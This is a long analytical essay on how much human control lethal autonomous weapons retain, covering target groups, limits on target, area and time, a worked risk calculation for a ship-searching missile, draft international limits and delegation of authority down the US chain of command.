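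*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes the share of the decision left to people depend on how uncertain the target is, and compares two American mistakes. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military agency. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort over northern Iraq, American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters that they took for Iraqi ones. The error in Belgrade was in the planning data, so a person asked to approve the release of the bombs would probably have done so, even though a known, fixed target should have made this the easy case. Avoiding the helicopter shootdown required better judgment on the spot.

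The comparison suggests dividing the steps by asking, for each one, what fact would make the attack wrong and who or what could notice it in time. A planner can catch an outdated map. Software can often detect a failing sensor faster than a person. Only someone or something observing the target just before impact can notice a surrender. If such a fact may appear late and the machine can't recognise it, a person needs to keep the power to approve or abort the attack. If a person can do neither, the commander should choose another weapon or another time.

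### When a group counts as a target

The scale does not specify whether a "target" can be a group. American policy accepts groups, but the limit on what counts as one is the hardest boundary to apply. The Department of Defense defines a specific target group to include a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target or even a specific type, such as one model of tank.

An operator who selects a group of targets does not have to select each target in it. The CBU-105, an air-dropped munition that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small charges called skeets over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Each skeet searches for a vehicle and attacks it. The directive plainly allows this because the pilot chose the group, though CNAS notes that some readers think the directive rules it out because nobody chose the individual vehicles.

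In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre pointed out in 2014 that the same munition would be selecting its own targets if a crew launched it into an area without knowing of particular vehicles there. Scharre compared it with the Harpy, whose seeker may work much like that of an ordinary anti-radar missile. But the Harpy flies for longer and its seeker probably covers a wider area, so its crew knows only the class of target.

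Flight time matters so much because a group can disperse. The skeets arrive before the vehicles can go far. A slower weapon may arrive after the vehicles have stopped being a group, and the directive doesn't specify how close together they must stay to count as one.

### The scattered tanks

In the Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones start detecting them individually. This raises the question of whether people or the drones selected those tanks as targets.

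If a sensor has tracked a tank continuously since the commander's decision, the commander selected that tank. This is true even if the tanks have since scattered, because the tracked tank can still be identified as one of the originals.

If the sensors lost contact, the swarm can identify a tank only by its appearance and location. A tank that averages 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Tanks from another unit may be there too, along with abandoned vehicles or friendly tanks of the same model. The swarm is now selecting the targets, and the commander has approved only a type of target and an area. A tighter boundary reduces the danger, but the commander still hasn't approved a specific group of tanks.

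The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s supports this reading. The crew fired it at a ship whose bearing and approximate range they knew. If the missile found nothing on arrival, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. CNAS classes it as an autonomous weapon, although the crew meant to hit one particular ship. The scattered tanks present the same problem, but there is more around them that could be hit by mistake.

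The swarm could instead send images to an operator who selects which tanks to attack. That would be level 2 or 3.

The answer affects whether the brigade may continue. The directive requires the senior commanders of US forces in each region to prevent anyone from using a weapon without specific approval, unless it belongs to a category exempt from senior review. If the swarm is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon, the brigade commander can't authorise a free search by radio.

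The directive's first edition, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, addressed part of this problem by requiring designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets or groups if it lost communications. The 2023 edition omits that requirement. A drone intended to select new targets after losing communications would now count as autonomous and would normally still need senior review, but the omission leaves more to be specified in the order.

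The order should have identified the tanks by facts that would still distinguish them later, and specified what would happen if those facts no longer held. An adequate version might read:

> Attack the ten tanks seen at the crossroads at 14:10. If tracking lapses for more than two minutes, or fewer than six remain together, hold fire and send images to the brigade. Only the brigade commander may name new targets. If the link is down, leave the area without attacking.

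The numbers are examples, and real ones would depend on the terrain and the sensors. The brigade would also need to know that the swarm can follow such an order, since a drone that cannot count tanks or measure a lapse in tracking will ignore both conditions.

Tanks routinely scatter when drones approach, so this order gives them an easy way to escape, and a commander may object to it for that reason. The commander can accept the risks of a free search instead, but only with a weapon approved for it and after considering everything in the woods that might resemble a tank.

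### One machine, several levels

Orders and settings alone can move a weapon between levels, as they can between the American categories. Just Security describes five recent examples. The table separates the reported use or design from claims by makers, analysts and opponents.

| System | Reported use or design | Claims about autonomy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition | Operators largely piloted earlier versions until the final dive; guidance could pursue a selected target after the link failed | No reported dispute over who selects | 1 |
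| Altius 600 and 700, American drones | Their maker, Anduril, has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop" | Anduril says its software lets one person command a team; its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator decides whether to attack | 4 as marketed, 3 as the chief executive described it |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia; operators reportedly selected the final target groups on screen | Onboard software could reportedly identify and prioritise targets after losing the signal | 1 or 2, if operators made the selection |
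| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone | A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces | Some analysts infer full autonomy; its maker, STM, disputes this | 1 or 5, depending on who is right |
| V2U, a Russian munition | Russia deployed it in February 2025 | Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous; it can reportedly select and attack without an operator | 5, if the reports are right |

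The Altius is the clearest example of one machine with two levels of human control. Both descriptions of the operator's role come from Anduril, and a company has reasons to emphasise autonomy to some audiences and restraint to others. A buyer should ask which mode the contract covers and who can change the mode.

The dispute over the Kargu-2 is about what it means to attack without a data link. A drone can lose its link after an operator has chosen the target, as the Switchblade can, and still be at level 1. It can also fly off with no link and select a target itself. The absence of a link therefore does not prove that the drone selected anyone. STM's statement that operators carry out precision strikes describes how the company intends customers to use the weapon and is not evidence of what happened in Libya.

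Similarly, the existence of software that can prioritise targets after a signal fails does not establish that any drone relied on it during the Spiderweb raid. Ukrainian intelligence, as a source on the V2U, belongs to a party to the war, but Ukraine is also well placed to recover the wreckage. Wreckage can show what a weapon is able to do, but it is less likely to show what its crew told it to attack on a particular flight.

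### Whether a person must authorise each attack

The disagreement over levels is strongest in close ground combat. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that a person must make the lethal decision there. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

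Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the sensor feeds. Autonomous weapons may also work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace. But a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos holds that telling these apart takes a kind of judgment that computation cannot replace.

The incident is weak evidence for this conclusion. Every source pointed the same way, so a machine with the same information would probably have fired too. The example of the child is better evidence, because the answer depends on intentions and context that a camera doesn't record directly. But the claim that AI can never make such distinctions is a forecast about technology. It would be safer to require a person to make these decisions until tests show that a machine can do the job in comparable conditions.

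Critics of the requirement reply that people often make mistakes. CNAS reports that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, mostly by human operators. The figure comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, whose report (CNA, 2018) gives several examples. In Kunar in 2011, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men preparing a position. The soldiers' commander approved an attack that killed one girl and wounded four.

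The figure is less precise than it looks. Both texts refer to half of *casualties*, but an endnote in the CNAS paper describes half of more than 1,000 *incidents*, and an incident may involve one victim or twenty. The figure also excludes occasions when a soldier looked again and held fire. Most importantly, it doesn't show how often a machine would make mistakes in the same situations. CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks with and without autonomy, which would be much stronger evidence.

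One of CNA's cases supports both sides, because people made the mistake that led to an attack and other people limited the harm. In Uruzgan in February 2010, a drone crew watched three vehicles for hours and described them to troops on the ground as a threat. Image analysts had reported children, but the crew did not pass this on. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in bright clothing running from the vehicles and realised that they might be women, although nobody had told them to look for this.

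CNA argues for moving human judgment earlier. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need heavy weapons less. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. This is good evidence for better planning, but it does not show that the final human decision can be dropped, because soldiers kept making that decision throughout.

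CNAS objects that human approval at every step is impractical. The CBU-105's skeets attack within seconds of release, so approving each one would take 40 operators. CNAS also fears that a blanket rule requiring live supervision would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could kill more civilians. The objection is sound against approving every impact, but it does not apply to Ramos's requirement that a person authorise the attack, which the pilot meets by choosing the group of vehicles.

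The remaining dispute is whether a machine may choose its own targets where fighters and civilians mix. The evidence from Afghanistan gives no reason to allow it yet. The case for autonomy is better at sea, underwater and in the air. Ramos, CNA, and Amoroso and Tamburrini all treat such settings as easier, though Amoroso and Tamburrini would still keep a person in a position to approve or veto.

### Whether a program is itself human control

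The level would matter much less if autonomous control is already human control, as a 2018 post on the humanitarian law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues. On this view, people write the software, so it carries out a decision process that people defined. The choice is then between a decision someone makes live and one that people specified earlier. The post does not represent the ICRC's position.

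The argument is a useful correction to talk of machines "taking over". It also means that a threshold in the software is a human decision, and somebody should be responsible for it as they would be for an order. But the people who set the threshold do not know what conditions will be like in a particular village at the time of an attack. The post acknowledges that the human decision may become broader and more like a policy, and that the law may still require considerable direct human involvement in some attacks.

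Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places human control at the planning stage. People can decide at that stage whether to attack a known bunker, but not whether to attack something the weapon comes across later, particularly among civilians.

The argument that people define the decision process is harder to sustain when the machine learns. A reader of the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learns after they have finished. The reply was that developers must restrict what it can learn and verify the result, but it left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. The difficulty remains even if the system stops learning before deployment. Engineers who train a neural network on pictures of tanks choose the pictures and test the results, but nobody writes the rule by which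 the network recognises a tank, so people have only partly defined the decision process.

### Software that only recommends targets

AI that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person is at level 2 if it offers several targets to choose from, and at level 3 if it presents one for approval. The difference can be small. A list of 20 candidates with one highlighted in red is formally level 2, but a tired operator may only consider whether to approve the highlighted one, as at level 3.

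American policy classes a weapon with this function as semi-autonomous, but the directive does not cover software outside a weapon system, even if that software produces the list from which every target comes. In 2018, CNA urged governments to include such tools in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to clarify where "agentic" systems fit. These are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders.

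The Uruzgan attack shows why a person's formal authority may not be enough. The troops on the ground made the decision, but they relied on a description that left out the children. Recommendation software can filter information in the same way, and faster. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require weapons to show operators the information behind a suggestion in a form they can understand, and to explain why it was made. They concede that many neural networks could not do this at the time of writing. Where software still can't do it, the operator needs a separate source to check, such as a live camera feed or a report from someone who can see the target, and enough time to reject the recommendation.

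## Setting limits on target, area and time

A commander who lets a weapon select individual targets can still decide where and when it uses force. The commander can limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, how many attacks it may make, and when it must stop. The commander has in effect approved in advance any attack the weapon makes within those limits.

In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American military lawyers Cherry and Johnson compare a machine's programmed limits with the orders given to a Marine platoon. The platoon knows its mission and its commander's goals, and works out the details within the law, its rules of engagement and its standing procedures. Similarly, a self-driving car chooses how to drive, but it operates within geographic restrictions and has mechanisms that return control to a person.

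The comparison holds for explicit limits but not for situations they don't cover. Marines who come across a wedding party inside their area of operations will realise that whoever wrote the order didn't have this in mind. A weapon applies only the limits that somebody has programmed, so its commander has to anticipate such situations beforehand.

### What each limit does

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, says that limits compensate for what the person activating the weapon cannot know about its targets. They narrow the possible outcomes enough for that person to be reasonably certain of the effects.

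A limit on targets covers the type of object, such as warships, and the precision of the target profile, which is the set of measurable features the weapon uses to identify a target. A profile might combine a ship's size, speed, heat and radar signals. A limit on area can be a fixed position or a boundary on a map, and staff can mark schools and hospitals inside the boundary as places the weapon must not strike.

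A limit on duration reduces the chance that civilians will enter the area or soldiers will surrender while the weapon is still searching. A limit on the number of engagements caps the total damage but does not make the first attack safer. Stopping conditions specify what the weapon does if it crosses its boundary, runs out of time or malfunctions, such as shutting down, destroying itself or flying to a specified place.

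A strict limit of one kind can partly make up for a loose limit of another. Boulanin and colleagues would allow a weapon to operate for a long time only with narrower target profiles, tighter boundaries, fail-safe mechanisms and more control over who enters the area. They tested combinations of limits at a workshop, using realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination suits every case. For example, jamming can prevent an operator from intervening, so a commander who expects it has to rely more on limits set before launch.

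### The American requirement on time and area

The Department of Defense requires its weapons to finish engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get input from an operator.

The 2012 edition of the directive, as CNAS quotes it, mentioned only the timeframe. Under that wording alone, a weapon that attacked something 20 miles outside its search area could still have complied if it attacked within the timeframe. The 2023 edition added the geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include weather, altitude or the presence of friendly forces.

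This requirement holds the weapon to the commander's intentions without restricting what they may be. A three-week search of a whole province could satisfy it if the commander wanted one and tests showed the weapon would stay within those bounds. Any limits on those intentions have to come from the law, the terms on which officials approved the weapon, and the commander's orders, including the rules of engagement.

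The requirement also works only if the commander's intention is precise enough for someone to check the weapon against it. "Search the northern sector this afternoon" is too vague. A usable instruction gives the coordinates of the boundary, the minute at which the search ends, and what the weapon does then. The last item is especially important for a munition with no radio link. An operator can't send it further input, so it is only permitted to end the engagement, and someone has to decide in advance whether that means disarming, self-destructing or coming down in a chosen place.

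### What earlier weapons show

American forces have long restricted their autonomous weapons by target, area and time. According to CNAS, the weapons compared what they detected with a library of approved target signatures and attacked only what matched. Limits on the search area and authorised duration restricted them further. Three American weapons and one Israeli weapon show how differently designers have combined these limits.

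| Weapon | Target class | Area | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR, a deep-water mine | Hostile submarines | Fixed position on the ocean floor | Waits for a submarine to pass | Entered service in 1979 |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships | Grows with the time the target has had to move | One flight | Entered service in the early 1980s; retired without use in combat |
| LOCAAS, a small search-and-attack munition | Vehicles in its library, chiefly missile launchers | 62 square miles after a 70-mile flight | Whatever its fuel allows | Passed its tests but never entered service |
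| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition | Radars that are transmitting | A wide area | Many hours | Entered service |

The CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", had tight limits on target and place and a loose one on time. A crew anchored it to the ocean floor and activated it. Its upward-looking sonar filtered out surface ships, and it released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarine crews would know where the mines were and avoid them.

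The second reason depends on people giving every ally accurate, up-to-date positions. The long wait also creates a risk that the sonar can't reduce, because a submarine would sound the same after a ceasefire as it did before. A weapon that waits for months therefore needs an expiry date or some way for its owner to switch it off. Directive 3000.09 would not require either for a modern CAPTOR, because it excludes mines.

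Searching everywhere the target ship could have reached was a sensible way for the Tomahawk anti-ship missile to find it, but did little to protect other vessels. The search area grew as the launching crew's information got older, so the missile had the largest area to search when the crew knew least about what it would find there.

The United States developed LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt ballistic missile launchers that fired and then drove off to hide. It could search more than 62 square miles if the area was closer to the launch point, because it arrived with more fuel. The tests succeeded, but CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially for larger search areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator help, but it would have added cost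 and given the enemy something to attack.

A circle of 62 square miles has a radius of less than four and a half miles, so a launcher driving from its centre at 30 miles an hour would be outside it in nine minutes. LOCAAS could therefore search a small area only if the intelligence was very recent, and older intelligence required the larger areas that worried the Pentagon. The Navy accepted a search area for the Tomahawk that could be many times larger, probably because the open sea contains far fewer things that resemble a warship than the land contains vehicles that resemble a missile launcher. The size of a search area is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one also knows what else is in it.

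Harpy's target profile is narrow because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, but it searches a wide area for a long time. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes the launch as the last human decision. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputed this, telling Saxon in 2015 that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets and that the loitering mode does not exist in current systems. But its promotional material described Harpy as loitering for many hours and autonomously detecting and destroying radars. Buyers should ask which account applies to the version on offer. If no person confirms the radar, the limits set by the launch crew are the only human control over where and when Harpy attacks.

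### A worked example: searching for a ship

Suppose a patrol aircraft saw an enemy warship 30 minutes ago and then lost it. The ship's top speed is 30 knots (nautical miles an hour), so it must be within 15 nautical miles of where the aircraft saw it. A circle of that radius covers π × 15², or about 707 square nautical miles. When the time doubles to 60 minutes, the radius doubles to 30 nautical miles and the area quadruples to about 2,827 square nautical miles.

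Suppose also that there are 0.01 other vessels per square nautical mile, and that a missile has a 1% chance of misclassifying each one as the warship. The 30-minute circle contains about seven other vessels. The chance of classifying all seven correctly is 0.99 to the power of seven, or about 93%, so the chance of at least one misclassification is 7%. The 60-minute circle contains about 28 vessels, so that chance rises to 25%.

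In general, if the ship's speed is v, the time since the last sighting is t, the density of other vessels is d and the chance of misclassifying each is p:

Chance of at least one misclassification = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N = d × π × (v × t)²

| Time since last sighting | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other vessels | Chance of at least one misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
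| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 7 | 7% |
| 45 minutes | 22.5 | 1,590 | 16 | 15% |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 2,827 | 28 | 25% |

The risk depends on the time since the last sighting, not the time since launch. If the commander launches on a 30-minute-old sighting and the missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the risk is already 15% by then, and the circle keeps growing while the missile searches.

A commander can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. If the highest acceptable chance of a misclassification is 5%, the circle can contain at most about five other vessels, so the search has to finish within about 25 minutes of the last sighting. With a 15-minute flight, that leaves ten minutes for reporting the ship, approving the launch and searching. Better information might help more than a faster missile. If the aircraft detected the ship turning and staff can confine its course to a quarter of the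 circle, the area to search an hour after the sighting is the same as it would be after 30 minutes with no known course.

These figures are based on two assumptions that cannot be relied on: that the missile examines every vessel exactly once, and that its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vessel does not make a mistake about the next more likely.

Four missiles that each search the whole circle will examine every vessel four times. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one misclassification would rise from 7% to 25% at 30 minutes, and from 25% to 68% at 60 minutes. But four missiles with the same software would probably misclassify the same ferry, so the actual chances would be lower.

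A single cause may also make the missile misclassify many vessels. In the extreme case, a condition such as heavy rain makes it misclassify everything on 1% of days and nothing on the others. The chance of at least one mistake on a given day is then only 1%, however large the circle. But a commander who fires several missiles on a bad day could hit several civilian ships. Limiting the number of engagements helps mainly on such days.

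A missile that stops at its first match may not examine every vessel. If it always recognises the real warship and comes across the vessels in random order, it will pass, on average, only half of the others before it finds the warship. The chance that it attacks the wrong ship is then about 3% for the 30-minute circle and 13% for the 60-minute one. A missile that often fails to recognise the warship will search for longer, so its risk will be closer to the figures in the table.

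The 1% figure probably matters most. It would come from tests, and it holds only if the vessels in the circle resemble those in the tests. An enemy captain has good reason to sail close to merchant ships or imitate their signals. Density also varies, and in a shipping lane ten times as crowded, the risk at 30 minutes is 51%, not 7%. Setting the software to require a closer match would reduce these mistakes, but the missile would also fail to recognise the real warship more often. The calculation is much more useful for comparing plans, such as launching now or waiting for a second sighting, than for predicting how often a weapon will hit the wrong ship.

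### Proposals for international limits

Governments have accepted in principle that these limits matter. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group at the Geneva talks concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, adds limits on geographical scope and on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out on its own. It also covers timely deactivation or self-destruction, and would stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

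The draft gives no numbers and says only that states "should" take these measures. It does, however, prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander who could not explain why a search area was safe would therefore have difficulty showing that they had complied with the prohibition, even though the draft sets no maximum area.

Boulanin and colleagues disagree with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which co-sponsored their study, about how much to fix in advance. Boulanin and colleagues would let the combination of limits depend on the weapon, the surroundings and the users. They consider attacks on people especially risky and would require human supervision or direct control of them in all circumstances. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two fixed rules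 in addition to the group's measures. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC has sought since 2021. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The second rule would exclude objects that become targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. Unlike a warship, which rarely changes status, such an object can become civilian again while still matching the weapon's target description. The Red Cross gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. A weapon searching for that bus might still attack it.

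The rule would be easy to check and would not require anyone to estimate probabilities. But it would stop armies from using autonomous weapons against pickup trucks with machine guns or buildings that serve as headquarters, and an enemy could respond by moving its troops in civilian vehicles. Armies could still attack these targets with weapons aimed by a person, so the rule would restrict them most where jamming makes that difficult.

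Most current practice already fits within the rule. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or excluded, but warns that these constraints are loosening. The expert group also loosened the limits in its drafts. The December draft restricted the weapons to "military objects" and to a defined perimeter. By July 2026 the group's draft report had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and the Red Cross asked the group to restore it.

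The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Anyone citing the agreed limits should therefore quote the final report, listed by the UN disarmament office (UNODA) as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and not the December draft.

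States can interpret agreed wording differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the day the text was adopted that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, or require constant direct human control. On this reading, limits set before launch can be enough.

### What the numbers cannot settle

A limit on area controls where the weapon searches, but not who will be there. Suppose staff confirm that a road is empty at dawn and launch a munition that searches for three hours. If a market opens beside the road two hours into the search, their information is out of date. An armoured vehicle parked at the market would still match the target profile, so even a weapon that never misclassified anything could kill shoppers by attacking it. The ship calculation leaves out this harm because it counts only attacks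 on the wrong object.

One remedy is to base the time limit on how long the planners' information will remain true. If a market in the search area opens at eight, the weapon should stop searching before people start to arrive, even if it has fuel left. This works only for changes that someone can foresee, which excludes refugees taking an unexpected route.

Forces can also control who enters the area. Boulanin and colleagues point to exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, and barriers and warnings on land, which forces already use around anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. Such measures are easier to enforce at sea than in a town, and the commander still has a duty to judge each attack. A fishing boat is still civilian if its crew ignores the warning or never hears it. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that where circumstances could change enough to invalidate the plan,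 someone has to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.

Proportionality also depends on how many people a mistake could kill. The 7% in the example is only the chance of a mistake, and it is the same whether the misclassified vessel is a barge with two people aboard or a ferry with 600. Staff could estimate the number of people on each vessel and calculate an expected number of deaths, but they would still have to decide whether sinking this warship today justified that risk. Boulanin and colleagues accept that statistics can inform this decision but report that many experts think no calculation can replace the human judgment the law requires.

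The limits on target, area and time determine how much the commander has to judge at once. Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from that moment. If so, doubling the search time adds to the civilian harm that the commander has to weigh before activation.

The search should also end when destroying the target would no longer bring a military advantage. A munition searching for a radar to protect a group of aircraft should stop once the aircraft are out of danger, unless the commander has a separate reason for wanting the radar destroyed.

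## Passing authority down the chain of command

Limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and time hold only if it is clear who may set and relax them. In the United States, two lines of authority run down from the president and the defence secretary. The operational line goes to the combatant commanders, who each direct American forces in one region or for one function, such as cyber operations. It then runs through task forces and units to the weapon's operator. The other line goes to the military services, which recruit, train and equip forces, including these operators, but do not direct them in combat.

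### The six phases of targeting

American forces plan attacks through the joint targeting cycle. Its six phases can overlap, and staff repeat them throughout an operation. Cherry and Johnson argue that this cycle, together with Directive 3000.09 and the rules of engagement, already gives people enough command over autonomous weapons. To test the argument, suppose a task force wants to clear a path for an air raid with a munition that searches for air-defence radars.

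In phase 1, the joint force commander sets the purpose, with guidance from the president and the defence secretary. The machine has no part in this decision. In this example, the purpose is to get the aircraft across the coast safely on one night.

In phase 2, staff choose possible targets and validate each one, which means checking that it serves the purpose, is a lawful military objective and falls within the rules of engagement. Some valid targets go on a restricted list, with conditions on how forces may attack them. Software could suggest targets, but Cherry and Johnson would let it validate them on its own only if that met the legal and policy requirements. The radar munition already causes difficulty in this phase, because staff can validate the three radars they have located but only a description of a fourth, which the enemy has kept switched off.

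In phase 3, the choice of weapon, staff compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm from each. For a munition that searches for radars, the estimate covers harm anywhere it might find one. Cherry and Johnson conclude from the duty to take precautions that the law prohibits using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would achieve the same effect with less harm to civilians and no undue risk to friendly forces.

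In phase 4, the commander approves, rejects or changes the plan, judges whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and assigns the mission to a unit. These decisions set the outer limits on where and when force may be used. The approval holds only while the facts behind it remain true, and new information about civilians reopens the question of whether the harm would be excessive.

In phase 5, the unit plans and carries out the attack. Its commander sets the search boundary and the launch time, and an operator activates the munition. The munition then selects the specific radar to attack, which determines the exact place and time of the attack.

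In phase 6, staff assess the result and decide whether to attack again. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, expects many strikes deep in enemy territory to go unobserved, which would delay the assessment. A commander might then send more munitions against radars that have already been destroyed.

Phase 5 is the weak point. American doctrine separates deliberate targeting, against targets that staff validated beforehand, from dynamic targeting, against targets that turn up during the operation. For a dynamic target, the unit runs through a shortened version of phases 2 to 4. People check that the object is lawful, compare weapons and estimate the harm, and a commander approves the attack. A munition that comes across the fourth radar strikes it without anyone taking these steps.

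Cherry and Johnson answer that a system may perform any or all of these steps if its developers designed, tested and certified it to do so and its use complies with the law. This explains when the system may proceed, but no commander has specifically approved the fourth radar. It is approved only if the approval in phase 4 is read as covering every radar that fits the description within the area and period. That reading is defensible for a military radar that is transmitting, but much less so for a truck. The cycle is therefore better at ensuring that people decide on the purpose and the weapon than at ensuring that they decide on each target.

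Cherry and Johnson cite the January 2013 edition of the targeting doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) replaced it, keeping the targeting cycle and clarifying the roles of the commander's staff, the component commands and the board that coordinates targeting. A later chart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), lists the publication without an edition date, and online access to current joint publications requires a military identity card. Staff should therefore take exact duties from the restricted library rather than from an article. Allied headquarters have their own doctrine, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). Under the American edition, commanders are to follow a multinational command's doctrine where it is consistent with US law and doctrine, even if the United States has not ratified it.

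### How rules of engagement narrow the weapon's task

Rules of engagement are directives from competent authority that set when and within what limits forces may start or continue to use force. They are usually stricter than the law of armed conflict because they also reflect policy. For example, the law might permit an attack on a radar near a neutral border, while the rules forbid it because the government does not want to widen the war. Cherry and Johnson point out that the rules can restrict an autonomous weapon's targets, range, munitions and how long it operates over an area.

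Some rules, such as a ban on firing within ten kilometres of the border, translate easily into a weapon's settings. A rule that lets troops fire on people who show hostile intent is harder to translate because someone has to interpret behaviour. Staff can replace it with a cruder rule based on something a sensor can measure, or they can have people handle those engagements.

The president and the defence secretary approve the main rules for an American operation. Commanders below them may generally tighten these rules for their own forces but must ask permission to loosen them. Commanders can delegate only authority they hold, and they can withhold part of it, for instance by requiring their own approval for every attack inside a city. The main exception is self-defence, because American commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units.

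Each level thus passes on no more authority than it received. Suppose the Pentagon has approved the radar munition for searches of up to six hours. The combatant commander's rules exclude a strip along the border, the task force commander also excludes the city, and the brigade commander limits the search to two hours. The operator may end the search early but may not extend it, even though the munition has enough fuel for the full six hours the Pentagon approved.

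The White House's June 2026 *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* lists the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" as one aim of updating the directive. It does not specify which level of command should hold which authority. Its sentence about accountability "at every level of command" concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties and does not address who may authorise an attack.

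### What the directive asks of combatant commanders

Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders must ensure that each weapon is used only in ways covered by its testing, operator training and approval. They must also stop anyone from using a weapon that lacks a required senior approval. Deveraux also quotes duties to identify needs that such weapons might meet and to begin building the weapons into mission plans "as appropriate".

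The duty to stay within a weapon's approval matters most in practice, because it stops a commander from solving an urgent problem with the wrong weapon. For example, a task force commander might want to send a drone approved for attacking warships in open water against landing craft in a harbour. The drone is the same, but its tests did not include piers, cranes and fishing boats. The combatant commander cannot extend the approval, however good the military reasons, and has to ask the Pentagon for a new one or for a waiver.

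Passing authority down the chain of command works only if each commander who receives the weapon is also told the limits of its approval. A brigade commander who knows only that a drone is "approved" cannot tell that a harbour is outside those limits.

### Weapons control status

Air-defence units have a short way of delegating authority to fire. A commander sets one of three weapons control statuses, and the unit applies it until the commander changes it:

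- Weapons free: the unit may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: the unit may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: the unit may fire only in self-defence or in response to a specific order.

Suppose a missile battery is guarding an airfield in automatic mode, and its radar is tracking five objects. The table shows whether the battery may fire at each of them.

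| Object | Free | Tight | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter giving a valid friendly reply | No | No | No |
| Aircraft giving no reply, identity unknown | Yes | No | Only on a specific order |
| Airliner identified by its civil transponder | Yes, on a literal reading, but the law forbids it | No | No |
| Hostile cruise missile heading for a distant port | Yes | Yes | Only on a specific order |
| Hostile missile diving on the battery | Yes | Yes | Yes, in self-defence |

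Hostile missiles can be engaged under either weapons tight or weapons free. Moving from tight to free also permits fire on an unidentified aircraft, which may be an enemy bomber or a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. A commander can justify weapons free only after closing the airspace to civilians and giving friendly aircraft reliable ways to identify themselves, so that an unknown object is almost certainly hostile.

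The airliner is neutral, so nobody has identified it as friendly, and the literal wording of "free" allows the battery to fire on it. A human crew would hold fire because the law of armed conflict applies under every status, but software that sorts objects only into "friendly" and "not friendly" would fire.

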